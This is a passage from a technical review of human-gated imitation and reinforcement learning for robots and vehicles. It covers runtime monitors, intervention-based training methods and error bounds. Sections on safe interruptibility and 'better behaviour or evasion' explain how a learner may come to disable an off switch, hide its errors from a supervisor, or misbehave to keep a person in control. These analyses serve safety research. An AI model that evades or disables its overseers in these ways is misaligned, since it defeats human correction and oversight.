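In the first task, the gate almost always fired before a violation, but the takeover did not prevent it. Either the gate fired too late or the recovery policy was not good enough, and these figures do not show which. On the physical robot, the gate missed every violation that happened, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

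Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging because the gate could call a person instead. That would help only if the robot could pause or the warning came several seconds in advance.

### Runtime assurance in 2025 and 2026

Runtime assurance designs monitor a controller while it operates and override it when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller may be the most capable part of the system, but its commands take effect only while the monitor can justify them. One way to justify them is real-time reachability analysis, which calculates where the system could go next. This calculation has to finish while the system is still in the recoverable region.

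Several recent designs address overcautious proofs. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs a learned controller with a conventional one to keep a vehicle on a planned path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use several safe controllers for an autonomous mobile robot. Their system works out the recoverable region for the current conditions and can switch between the safe controllers during a recovery. This gives the learner more room than a single region for all conditions would. In their tests, the system remained safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller came from behaviour cloning.

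A safety filter is an alternative that calculates a safe command at each step instead of handing over to a separate controller. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, in which the commands change rapidly back and forth. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to address a similar problem when control switches between a robot and a person.

Safe controllers do not help if the monitor's information about the surroundings is wrong. Running several copies of the same vision network gives little protection, because the copies share the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture to perception by combining a learned perception system with safety components and letting them exchange information. The general approach is to use different algorithms or sensors that are less likely to fail together. For example, a laser scanner might detect a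 kerb that the camera misses, but the takeover would still be too late if the kerb were closer than the stopping distance.

A vehicle that avoids collisions may still fail to complete its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Suppose an electric car with 30 kilometres of range left has to reach a charger 25 kilometres away, and the learner proposes a detour that adds 10 kilometres. A collision monitor would allow the detour if it were free of obstacles, but by the time the battery ran low, no safe controller could get the car to the charger.

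## How interventions change what the learner learns

A takeover keeps the learner out of trouble once, but its effect on later behaviour depends on how the training method uses the record of the episode. That record contains three kinds of evidence. The expert's actions show what to do in that situation, the takeover shows that someone judged the learner's preceding actions to be bad, and the absence of a takeover at earlier steps suggests that the learner's actions there were tolerable. In the invented driving episode, steps 4 and 5 are corrections, step 3 led to the takeover, and nobody interrupted steps 1 and 2.

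HG-DAgger learns only from the corrections. Later methods learn from more of the recorded data, and some give the learner an incentive to trigger interventions or avoid them.

### Giving corrections more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, also train on the learner's own steps. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), draws half of every training batch from the person's steps and half from the learner's:

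loss = average of (policy's action − person's action)² + average of (policy's action − learner's recorded action)²

If the record holds 9,000 learner steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a learner step. The second average trains the policy to repeat its own actions, which is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one. A policy trained on corrections alone can change so much that it makes new mistakes in states where nobody has corrected it yet.

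IWR suits tasks with bottlenecks, such as pushing a rod through a ring. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand back control just after it, so giving their steps extra weight trains the learner more on the hardest part of the task.

In the experiments, operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and took control by moving a smartphone. They started with 30 demonstrations and collected three rounds of corrections. For comparison, they recorded extra full demonstrations with about the same number of human steps.

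| Training data and method | Threading a rod | Loading a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | 58% | 52% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 77% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 75% | 70% |
| IWR | 87% | 88% |

Most of IWR's advantage over HG-DAgger came from how it used the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to data collected with HG-DAgger, it reached 87% and 86%. The weighting also mattered, since a version that pooled all the steps without balancing them reached only 75% on the threading task. Each figure is the best result from any point in a training run, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

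IWR treats all the learner's steps alike, including the ones that led to a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove those. Their system, Sirius, sorts the record into four groups and weights each step like this:

weight = desired share of the training data ÷ actual share

The actual shares below are invented, but the desired shares follow Sirius's rules.

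| Type of step | Actual share | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 steps before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The learner's other steps | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. If another operator took four seconds to react, the first two seconds of each mistake would stay in the training data as if the operator had approved them.

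Liu and colleagues report that Sirius's policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In simulation, success fell when they removed the special treatment of any one group. The real-robot results are less certain because each task had one operator and one training run per method.

They also tested which attempts to keep when storage is limited to 500. Discarding those with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, which in one task meant more than 3,000 attempts, and training converged twice as fast. None of the other four rules they tried, including discarding the oldest attempts first, worked as well as keeping everything.

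### Learning values from takeovers

IWR and Sirius copy actions one step at a time. A value function instead estimates how good an action is in the long run, and the record of takeovers can train it without any reward from the environment.

The group behind EGPO did this in HACO, short for Human-AI Copilot Optimization, which replaces EGPO's trained expert with a person. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, record both the person's action and the learner's proposal at every step of a takeover. Training then lowers this quantity:

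preference loss = average of [*Q*(learner's proposal) − *Q*(person's action)]

A second loss term spreads the values to earlier steps, as AIM's consistency loss does. The policy chooses actions to maximise

*Q* + a bonus for varied actions − expected cost of future takeovers

The learner receives a penalty only at the first step of a takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's command and the person's, where each command is an arrow with one component for steering and one for acceleration. If the learner accelerates and the person brakes, and neither steers, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If both accelerate and the learner steers very slightly to one side, the penalty is close to 0. This measure ignores the size of a command, so if both brake without steering, the penalty is 0 even when the learner brakes gently and the person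 brakes hard.

The penalty depends on the angle because people react late. By the time they take over, the learner may already be correcting its own mistake, and a fixed penalty would then punish the correction. In MetaDrive, neither a learner with a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover nor a learner with no penalty completed a test drive. The one with the fixed penalty never left its starting point in the tests, while the other drove straight for the edge of the road so that the person would take over, much as EGPO's learner did.

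The full HACO method completed 83% of test drives after 30,000 training steps, of which the person controlled about 8,300. The training session took about 50 minutes and included 30 collisions. The best ordinary reinforcement learner reached 82% after a million steps and about 2,770 collisions. Because people usually slow a car down to rescue it, HACO's learner also picked up the unwanted habit of driving slowly and often giving way at junctions.

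HACO's preference loss has no natural limit, because training can always push the two values further apart. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use fixed targets instead. Their method is PVP:

value loss = average of [*Q*(person's action) − 1]² + average of [*Q*(learner's proposal) + 1]²

PVP adds the consistency loss that AIM later used, and its policy chooses the action with the highest *Q*. AIM trains a gate instead of a policy, so it reverses the signs of PVP's targets.

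Peng and colleagues compared four methods in MetaDrive, with people using a keyboard.

| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |

HACO's 14% is far below the 83% that its designers measured. The person used a steering wheel in their tests, which may explain part of the gap. Both groups ran most of their baselines only once or a few times because human time was scarce, so the ranking may depend a good deal on the controls and the individual person.

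The evidence for PVP's components is clearer. Without the consistency loss, success fell to 22%. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help, with success at 76%. In another driving simulator, CARLA, success fell from 73% to 20% when the learner chose its actions partly at random. People said this learner swerved unpredictably and was hard to correct in time.

PVP's target of +1 is for the value itself, so a long takeover is worth no more than a short one. A reward of +1 for every step under human control would instead add up, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a 50-step takeover would be worth about 39. Peng and colleagues tried a reward like this in preliminary tests. The learner misbehaved all the time to keep the person in control and learned nothing else. They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the learner's rejected proposals, because nobody executed those actions, so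 their consequences were unknown.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

A person can often recognise a mistake without knowing how best to correct it. For example, someone in the passenger seat may brake hard just before a collision, but a learner that copies this learns only to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid the situation.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore use only the timing of the takeover as a signal. The name stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, and the reward is

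- −1 for the learner's last step before a takeover
- 0 for every other step.

Reinforcement learning carries the penalty for an intervention back to earlier steps. The person's actions stay in the training data as experience, but the learner is not explicitly trained to copy them.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used experts of different skill levels. A separate value function determined when each expert took over, with a probability of about 95% if the expert's action was clearly better than the learner's. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

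| Task | Expert's score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The learners did far better than the experts who corrected them, whereas HG-DAgger's learners mostly performed close to the expert's level. Random takeovers gave much worse results, so most of the information came from when the experts took over.

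These simulated supervisors were unusual because they acted badly but judged well. RLIF's performance fell when the researchers made the judgement worse. Their theoretical guarantee also depends on good judgement. The learner's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the smaller of two shortfalls, the expert's and that of the policy behind the expert's judgement, plus a term for the mistakes that the expert tolerates. If the best policy scores 100, the expert 40 and the policy behind the expert's judgement 90, the first part of this limit is 10 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger.

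RLIF also worked on a real robot with a person intervening. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

### Corrections inside reinforcement learning

If a robot can detect whether it has finished the task, it can use that result as its reward and rely on corrections mainly to find success sooner. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works this way on physical robots. *ReF-HIL* (2026) explains that HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and corrections alongside the robot's own attempts and trains on all of them with off-policy reinforcement learning, which can learn from actions that someone else chose. The reward depends on the task, so a takeover is not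 rewarded or penalized in itself.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) used HIL-SERL's training method to study how people intervene. Eight participants each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers compared these steps against a well-trained reference policy and its value function.

The participants usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, rather than in response to a single bad action. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the intervention steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. Progress is still a weak predictor, because only about 18% of the steps that the progress model flagged were real interventions, compared with 11% for the action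 model.

The corrections were also poor. The actions people chose during takeovers led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

This is a problem for HACO and PVP, which always treat the person's action as better than the agent's. By this measure, at least 30% of their labels could be wrong. The measure depends on an estimated value function, and the participants controlled the arm with a 3D mouse, which may be harder than steering a car. But the result supports RLIF's premise that people are better at judging the agent's behavior than at correcting it. It also supports Sirius's choice to discard several steps before a takeover, since the last of those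 steps may be no worse than the earlier ones.

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to treat corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a bonus to each step under human control and trains two value networks, known as critics:

target for the task critic = task reward + γ × task critic's value at the next step

target for the optimistic critic = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value at the next step

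The policy is trained to maximise the optimistic critic's value and, with a weight of about 0.1, the probability of the person's actions. Suppose the bonus is 0.2, γ is 0.99 and the task critic values the next step at 0.6. The task critic then values a step under human control at 0.59, while the optimistic critic values it at 0.79, so the policy becomes more likely to try the person's action.

Both targets use the task critic to value the next step, so the bonus cannot spread to the steps that caused the takeover. With a single critic it would spread, and a takeover lasting 20 steps would be worth about 3.6 in bonuses. That is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the learner would gain by getting stuck. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

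As the learner improves, takeovers become rarer and the bonus loses its influence. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. HIL-SERL learned little in the short time allowed, so this result reflects its learning speed rather than what it can eventually achieve.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with experiments that use simulated supervisors. When the simulated supervisor responded to the quality of single actions, HG-DAgger ranked higher than it did with real people. When takeovers were random, HIL-SERL improved. Six methods ranked in the same order as they did with four human participants only when the simulated supervisor responded to progress. The comparison covers two tasks, but the concern applies to many results in this field, including AIM's, because they come from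 simulated supervisors that respond to single actions.

### Correcting large robot models

Robotics groups increasingly start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model already gets many tasks partly right, so it has less to learn from corrections, but retraining the whole network after each session takes a lot of computation.

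Teegavarapu and colleagues leave the large model unchanged after an initial round of training on 25 demonstrations. A small second policy learns to adjust its output:

executed action = large model's action + scale × adjustment

A test on a two-armed robot compared Q-OIL with reinforcement learning that also imitates the corrections but has no bonus. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. With the other method it never did, although it often picked up the bottle. In a second task, the robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method. People controlled a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18% versus 25% in the first task and 11% versus 24% in the second. These are small tests, but the gains came at the hardest stage of each task, where the corrections should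 matter most.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes three other ways researchers have used corrections. ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with a learned value function to fine-tune a large model from little data. HAPO uses interventions to steer such a model away from unsatisfactory movements. RaC learns from corrections how to recover from errors during long tasks.

### Whether the learner should take interruptions into account

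HACO and RLIF penalise takeovers on purpose. A learner can also learn to avoid takeovers without a designed penalty, because an interruption may reduce its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

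A simple example shows when this happens. An agent can enter a corridor or take another route that pays 6. In the corridor it can go on, which pays 10, or stop, which pays 0. Half the time, an overseer makes it stop. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms value the corridor differently:

- **Q-learning** uses the best action available at the next step. The value is the larger of 10 and 0, which is 10. The agent keeps choosing the corridor.
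- **Sarsa** uses the action that the system actually executes at the next step. The value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent takes the other route.

Suppose the agent can also disable the overseer's control before it enters the corridor, for a penalty of 3. The corridor then yields 10 − 3 = 7. For Sarsa, this is better than 6, so an agent that discovers the option will learn to use it. A Q-learning agent has no reason to interfere, because 7 is worse than the 10 it already expects.

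Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa is too after a small change. The changed version uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose next, even when the overseer makes it do something else. In the corridor, the value returns to 10 once the agent's policy has learned to go on. Q-OIL similarly calculates its task critic from the learner's own next action.

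The result holds only if the overseer lets some attempts continue, because a robot that is stopped every time never finds out that going on gives a reward of 10. The record also has to show that the robot stopped. If the overseer carries the robot away but the record shows that it went on and received 0, Q-learning will also value the corridor at 5. The guarantee applies to the end of a long learning process, so it does not cover an agent that already understands what its overseer does.

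Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the more general case in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. They find that some common algorithms completely ignore such changes, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce their reward. Developers can therefore influence how an agent responds to interruptions by choosing its algorithm. The analysis also covers action changes with other causes, such as an agent damaging itself, where ignoring the change would be a mistake.

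### Better behaviour or evasion

An agent that is indifferent to interruption can earn less reward. In the corridor, the Q-learning agent earns an average reward of 5 when it could have had a certain 6. This is the right choice if the overseer is there only during training and the corridor will later yield 10. If the interruptions are a permanent part of the work, as rain is for the robot, the agent that stays indoors earns more.

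A learner that is indifferent to takeovers would also waste information when its own mistakes cause them. A car that drifts to the edge of its lane should learn to avoid whatever made the driver grab the wheel, and RLIF's results depend on this kind of learning. Learning to avoid takeovers is useful as long as the easiest way to have fewer of them is to do the task better.

A learner penalized for takeovers can reduce the penalty either by making fewer mistakes or by having fewer of them noticed. Suppose a supervisor sees 90% of a robot's errors on the left of a workbench but only 30% on the right, where the arm blocks the view. The robot makes an error in 10% of its grasps on the left and 20% on the right. If the supervisor takes over after every error they see, the robot is penalized for 9% of its grasps on the left and 6% on the right, so the penalty favors the side where it makes more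 errors.

- On the left, the average penalty per grasp is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- On the right, it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

With RLIF's reward, the robot would learn to work on the right, where it makes twice as many errors. It would not need to understand the supervisor to learn this, just as the Road Runner agent did not need to understand its Blocker to get past it. A slow or tired supervisor creates similar gaps, because the learner receives no penalty for actions the supervisor fails to stop.

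A task reward helps because a learner that has to finish the job gains little from standing still. But the learner may still find a way to earn the reward while escaping the supervisor's attention, so a falling intervention rate does not necessarily mean that the learner has improved. By testing two learners without a supervisor, HACO's designers discovered that one would not move and the other drove off the road. Such a test may be dangerous with a physical robot or car. It is safer to have a second person review recordings of the uninterrupted steps for errors that the supervisor missed.

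## How gated learning compares with pure imitation

Gated learning needs a supervisor, a way to switch control and several rounds of training, while behaviour cloning needs only a set of recorded demonstrations. The main theoretical argument for the extra work is that a cloned policy's mistakes can compound over a long task.

### How errors build up

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, restate the standard bounds, which come from the original work on DAgger. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, each step the car spends off the road costs 1, and the expert never leaves the road. A cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. In the worst case, the cost builds up like this:

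1. At each step, the policy has a chance of at most ε of making its first mistake.
2. That mistake takes the car off the road, where no demonstration shows what to do, so the car stays there until the end.
3. A first mistake at step 1 therefore costs *T*, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on.
4. The expected cost is at most ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1], which is about ε*T*² ÷ 2.

The published bound is a little looser, at *T*²ε. If a policy errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's own route, the bound for a 100-step drive is 0.001 × 100² = 10 steps off the road. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

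DAgger trains on states that the learner reaches, so its ε is the error rate in those states. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Each of the *T* steps has a chance ε of a wrong action, so the expected cost is at most *uT*ε. If the expert can always limit the damage to one step off the road, *u* is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, *u* is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for cloning. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

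Part of the gap between 10 and 0.1 also comes from using the same ε in both bounds. A learner gets into more difficult states than an expert does, so a low error rate is harder to achieve in the states the learner visits. If its error rate there were 0.01, DAgger's bound would be 1.

Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger can reach a low error rate in these states by treating training as online learning. In each round, the learner chooses a policy and then finds out which states that policy has to handle. A method is "no-regret" if its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Fitting each new policy to the whole pool of labels has this property under suitable conditions. When those conditions hold and some policy could copy the expert well across the whole pool, at least one of DAgger's policies must do well in the states it reaches itself.

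This guarantee does not automatically extend to gated methods, because it assumes that the expert labels a fair sample of all the states the learner visits. HG-DAgger records labels only during takeovers, so if the supervisor misses a certain kind of mistake, the training data never includes the correction.

### When demonstrations may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning need not perform as badly as the quadratic bound suggests. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it assigns lower probability to the expert's actions. Developers commonly use this loss to train language models.

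Their argument looks at whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in a given state. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, both would pass through the same states, so the chance that an episode contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. An episode without a disagreement earns exactly what the expert would have earned. Any other episode loses at most *R*, the largest possible total reward. It follows that

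expected shortfall ≤ *R* × probability of at least one disagreement in an episode

The number of demonstrations needed to make this probability small does not depend on the length of the episode, as long as the set of candidate policies stays the same. With *n* demonstrations and a confidence of 1 − δ, the full result is

shortfall ≤ 8*R* × ln(2 × number of candidate policies ÷ δ) ÷ *n*

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8*R* × ln(40,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 8.5% of *R*. That percentage is the same whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward, *R* grows linearly with the length of the task, and so does the limit on the shortfall, as it does for DAgger. The example only illustrates the formula, because a neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies.

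The result does not contradict the older derivation. If one demonstrated episode in ten contains a single disagreement, ε is 0.001 for episodes of 100 steps and 0.0001 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so *T*²ε rises from 10 to 100. The bound grows tenfold rather than a hundredfold because the error rate per step falls as the episodes get longer, which the older analysis did not allow for.

Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states and two actions in which no method can beat a linear rate, even if it can query the expert and every mistake is recoverable. So no interactive method can improve on cloning in every task that meets their assumptions.

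Those assumptions matter a great deal for robots. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly from its own inputs. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network design as the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the amount by which the cloned policy fell short of the expert did not grow with episode length, but it did in a task that required closing a series of brackets in the right order, because longer series require a more complex policy.

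A person supervising a robot can see things that its cameras miss, so the robot may be unable to copy that person exactly, however many demonstrations it gets. The remaining errors can bring back the quadratic bound. The bound can also return when the expert acts partly at random, but interaction does not remove the problem in that case.

Foster and colleagues find tasks where interaction helps a lot, even under their assumptions. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but a simple second move can correct any first move. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. In another, a state the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is following. A learner that goes there on purpose needs only a few episodes, but DAgger gains nothing because it does not explore deliberately. Foster and colleagues call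 these examples somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help in practice too, for reasons current theory is too coarse to describe.

### Three regimes of distribution shift

Spencer and colleagues had already proposed a way to tell when interaction is necessary. They distinguish three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach.

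| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's states? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not essential | Enough demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though some only rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Further help from the expert |

They measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. In the Goldilocks regime this ratio is finite, and the cost of cloning is at most

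the smaller of ratio × *uT*ε and *T*²ε

With the earlier numbers and a ratio of 5, the bound is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. At a ratio of 100 or more, the bound returns to 10.

Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, lessens this problem without asking the expert for more labels. It runs the learner in a simulator to find out which states it visits, then adjusts the training loss to correct for the difference between those states and the expert's. One way is to give more weight to demonstrations of states that the learner visits often. Reweighting cannot help with states that appear in no demonstration.

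A learner with an imperfect camera is in the hard regime if it trains only on a careful driver who never approaches the edge of the lane. Pomerleau moved the problem towards the Goldilocks regime by adding shifted images that showed the road from off centre, paired with calculated steering corrections. Ross and colleagues' racing game fits the hard regime, since extra human laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track.

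A policy may also make most of its errors at the worst moments. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from recordings in which a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The policy can predict most actions correctly by repeating the previous one, but if it brakes by mistake while driving, it repeats that too and keeps braking. Its error rate on the recordings is low because the driver rarely switches between braking and accelerating, but its errors are concentrated at those switches.

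They also found that cloning did very well on common benchmarks for imitation methods, all of which were in the easy regime. Such benchmarks cannot show whether interaction prevents errors from building up. The more informative tests use cars and robots whose learners make mistakes that the demonstrations do not cover.

### HG-DAgger's test on a real car

Kelly and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, in which the driver chooses when to take over. Each method started from the same cloned policy and had the same budget of extra labels, which for cloning came from more ordinary driving. The finished policies drove the test car past simulated obstacles in five fixed layouts.

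| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap. However, judging by the collision rates, the cloned policy and DAgger's policy each drove only about a kilometre, and DAgger's policy had two incidents. If HG-DAgger's true rate were the same and incidents were independent, it would have no incidents in about 14% of tests of that length.

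The difference from cloning is larger, but the six departures occurred over five layouts and may share a cause. Kelly and colleagues say the limited data weakens the statistical significance of their results, and they treat this as a reason for further testing. Their simulations support the same ranking. Over eight obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either alternative for a given number of labels.

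### EGPO's test in a simulator

Peng and colleagues ran a larger test of EGPO, in which a trained expert policy takes over from a reinforcement learner, in the MetaDrive simulator. They trained the comparison methods on 250,000 recorded steps of the expert's driving. These methods included GAIL, which lets the learner practise in the simulator until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, and CQL, a form of reinforcement learning that can use recorded data. In the test, all the policies drove without the expert's help.

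| Method | Success | Crash cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| GAIL | 60% | 0.68 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| CQL | 72% | 0.24 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |

EGPO had the highest success rate of the trained learners, but the cloned policy had the lowest crash cost, probably in part because it drove more slowly. It averaged about 15 kilometres per hour, compared with 28 for EGPO.

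The cloned policy failed in 43% of its drives. Each crash adds 1 to the cost, so an average cost of 0.13 means at most 13% of drives included a crash. So at least 30% of drives failed without any recorded cost, perhaps because the car was too slow to arrive in time. A policy that often fails to arrive can look safe because it meets less traffic.

EGPO and cloning also differ in more than the source of their data, because EGPO also learns from a reward for progress. EGPO did nearly as well without that reward, so the reward explains only a small part of the gap between them. CQL closed over half of that gap without any interventions, which suggests that better use of recorded data explains more of it than the reward does.

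A small trial by Peng and colleagues compares the two approaches using more closely matched amounts of human time. A person supervised their EGPO learner for 15,000 steps, driving for only a small part of them, and the learner reached 90% success. The same person then recorded 15,000 steps of their own driving, and a policy cloned from these never completed a test drive.

The zero success rate of Peng and colleagues' cloned policy is surprisingly low, though. In Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive tests, a policy cloned from only 2,000 steps succeeded 33% of the time. Their expert was a trained policy and their set-up differed, but the contrast suggests that inconsistent human driving or the training procedure may have harmed Peng and colleagues' policy.

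### Interventions compared with extra demonstrations

If a learner trained with interventions beats one trained only on the original demonstrations, the interventions may have helped, or the learner may just have needed more data. *AutoIntervene* addresses this by testing three conditions. In the first, a gate that compares the robot's view and plan with past demonstrations called for help over two rounds in each of seven tasks. In the second, the operator decided when to switch. In the third, the operator recorded ten extra full demonstrations instead.

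| Training data | Added control time per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | None | 31% |
| Ten extra full demonstrations | 466 s | 56% |
| Takeovers chosen by the operator | 180 s | 69% |
| Takeovers chosen by the gate | 123 s | 80% |

Policies trained with the gate succeeded more often than those trained on extra demonstrations in all seven tasks, with about 74% less added control time. The human-gated policies also did better on average than those trained on extra demonstrations, but worse in three tasks. In one of these, folding a towel and packing it into a bag, they succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 40% for extra demonstrations, a difference of one success in 25 attempts.

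The time saving depends partly on how quickly the operator worked. The ten extra demonstrations took about 47 seconds each on average, compared with about 33 seconds for the first thirty. At the earlier pace, the extra demonstrations would have taken 326 seconds in total, and the gate would have saved 62% of the time.

On two longer tasks, the gains took more rounds to appear. For packing two towels into a box, success rose from 28% to 64% after two rounds and 88% after three, compared with 52% with extra demonstrations. For putting two towels and a cable into a bag, the gated policy succeeded 28% of the time after two rounds, the same as with extra demonstrations, and 48% after three.

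### Recovery and retrying

Takeovers may be useful partly because ordinary demonstrations contain so few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Their method collects such behaviour deliberately:

1. A policy trained on full demonstrations attempts the task while a person watches.
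2. When failure looks imminent, the person takes over and moves the robot back to a familiar state.
3. The person then completes the current part of the task.
4. The episode ends there, so the data does not include later parts of the task that started from a mixture of human and robot control.

Step 2 can undo progress, so it is a poor demonstration of how to finish quickly, but it teaches the robot to retry. Hu and colleagues argue that retrying is easier to learn than the task itself, because many states are good places to start again and few count as success. For example, a shirt can lie almost anywhere on a table before the robot hangs it, but its collar has to fit over the hanger precisely.

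If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, assuming the attempts are independent and the robot always gets back to a good position after a failure. If it gets back only 90% of the time, the chance is about 89%. Retrying makes the task take longer, and it does not help if the first attempt breaks something.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger-style corrections and with a single large batch of extra demonstrations, with the budget measured in recorded frames or hours. A real two-armed robot performed tasks that included hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. They report that their method reached higher success rates than either alternative and improved faster as the data grew. The abstract also reports a tenfold saving in collection time, but this is relative to the best earlier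 results from other projects. That difference can also reflect different robots and controls, so the comparison on the same robot is better evidence for the method.

Interventions do not always beat demonstrations when both use the same amount of human data. In Mandlekar and colleagues' rod-threading task, HG-DAgger did no better than extra full demonstrations, while IWR's weighted training did better than both. An engineer who collects interventions therefore also needs a training method that uses them well.

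### How the unit of effort changes the ranking

Even the theoretical comparison depends on how effort is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, so labelling one state counts as much as labelling a thousand. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the latest policy, picks one state at random from the run, has the expert label it with the correct action and updates the policy immediately.

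Labels within one demonstration are related to one another, while each of STAGGER's labels can influence which state the learner asks about next. Li and Zhang prove that, if the learner can represent a consistent expert's policy, STAGGER has a better guarantee than cloning when

cost of an interactive label ÷ cost of a recorded label is well below *R* ÷ *u*

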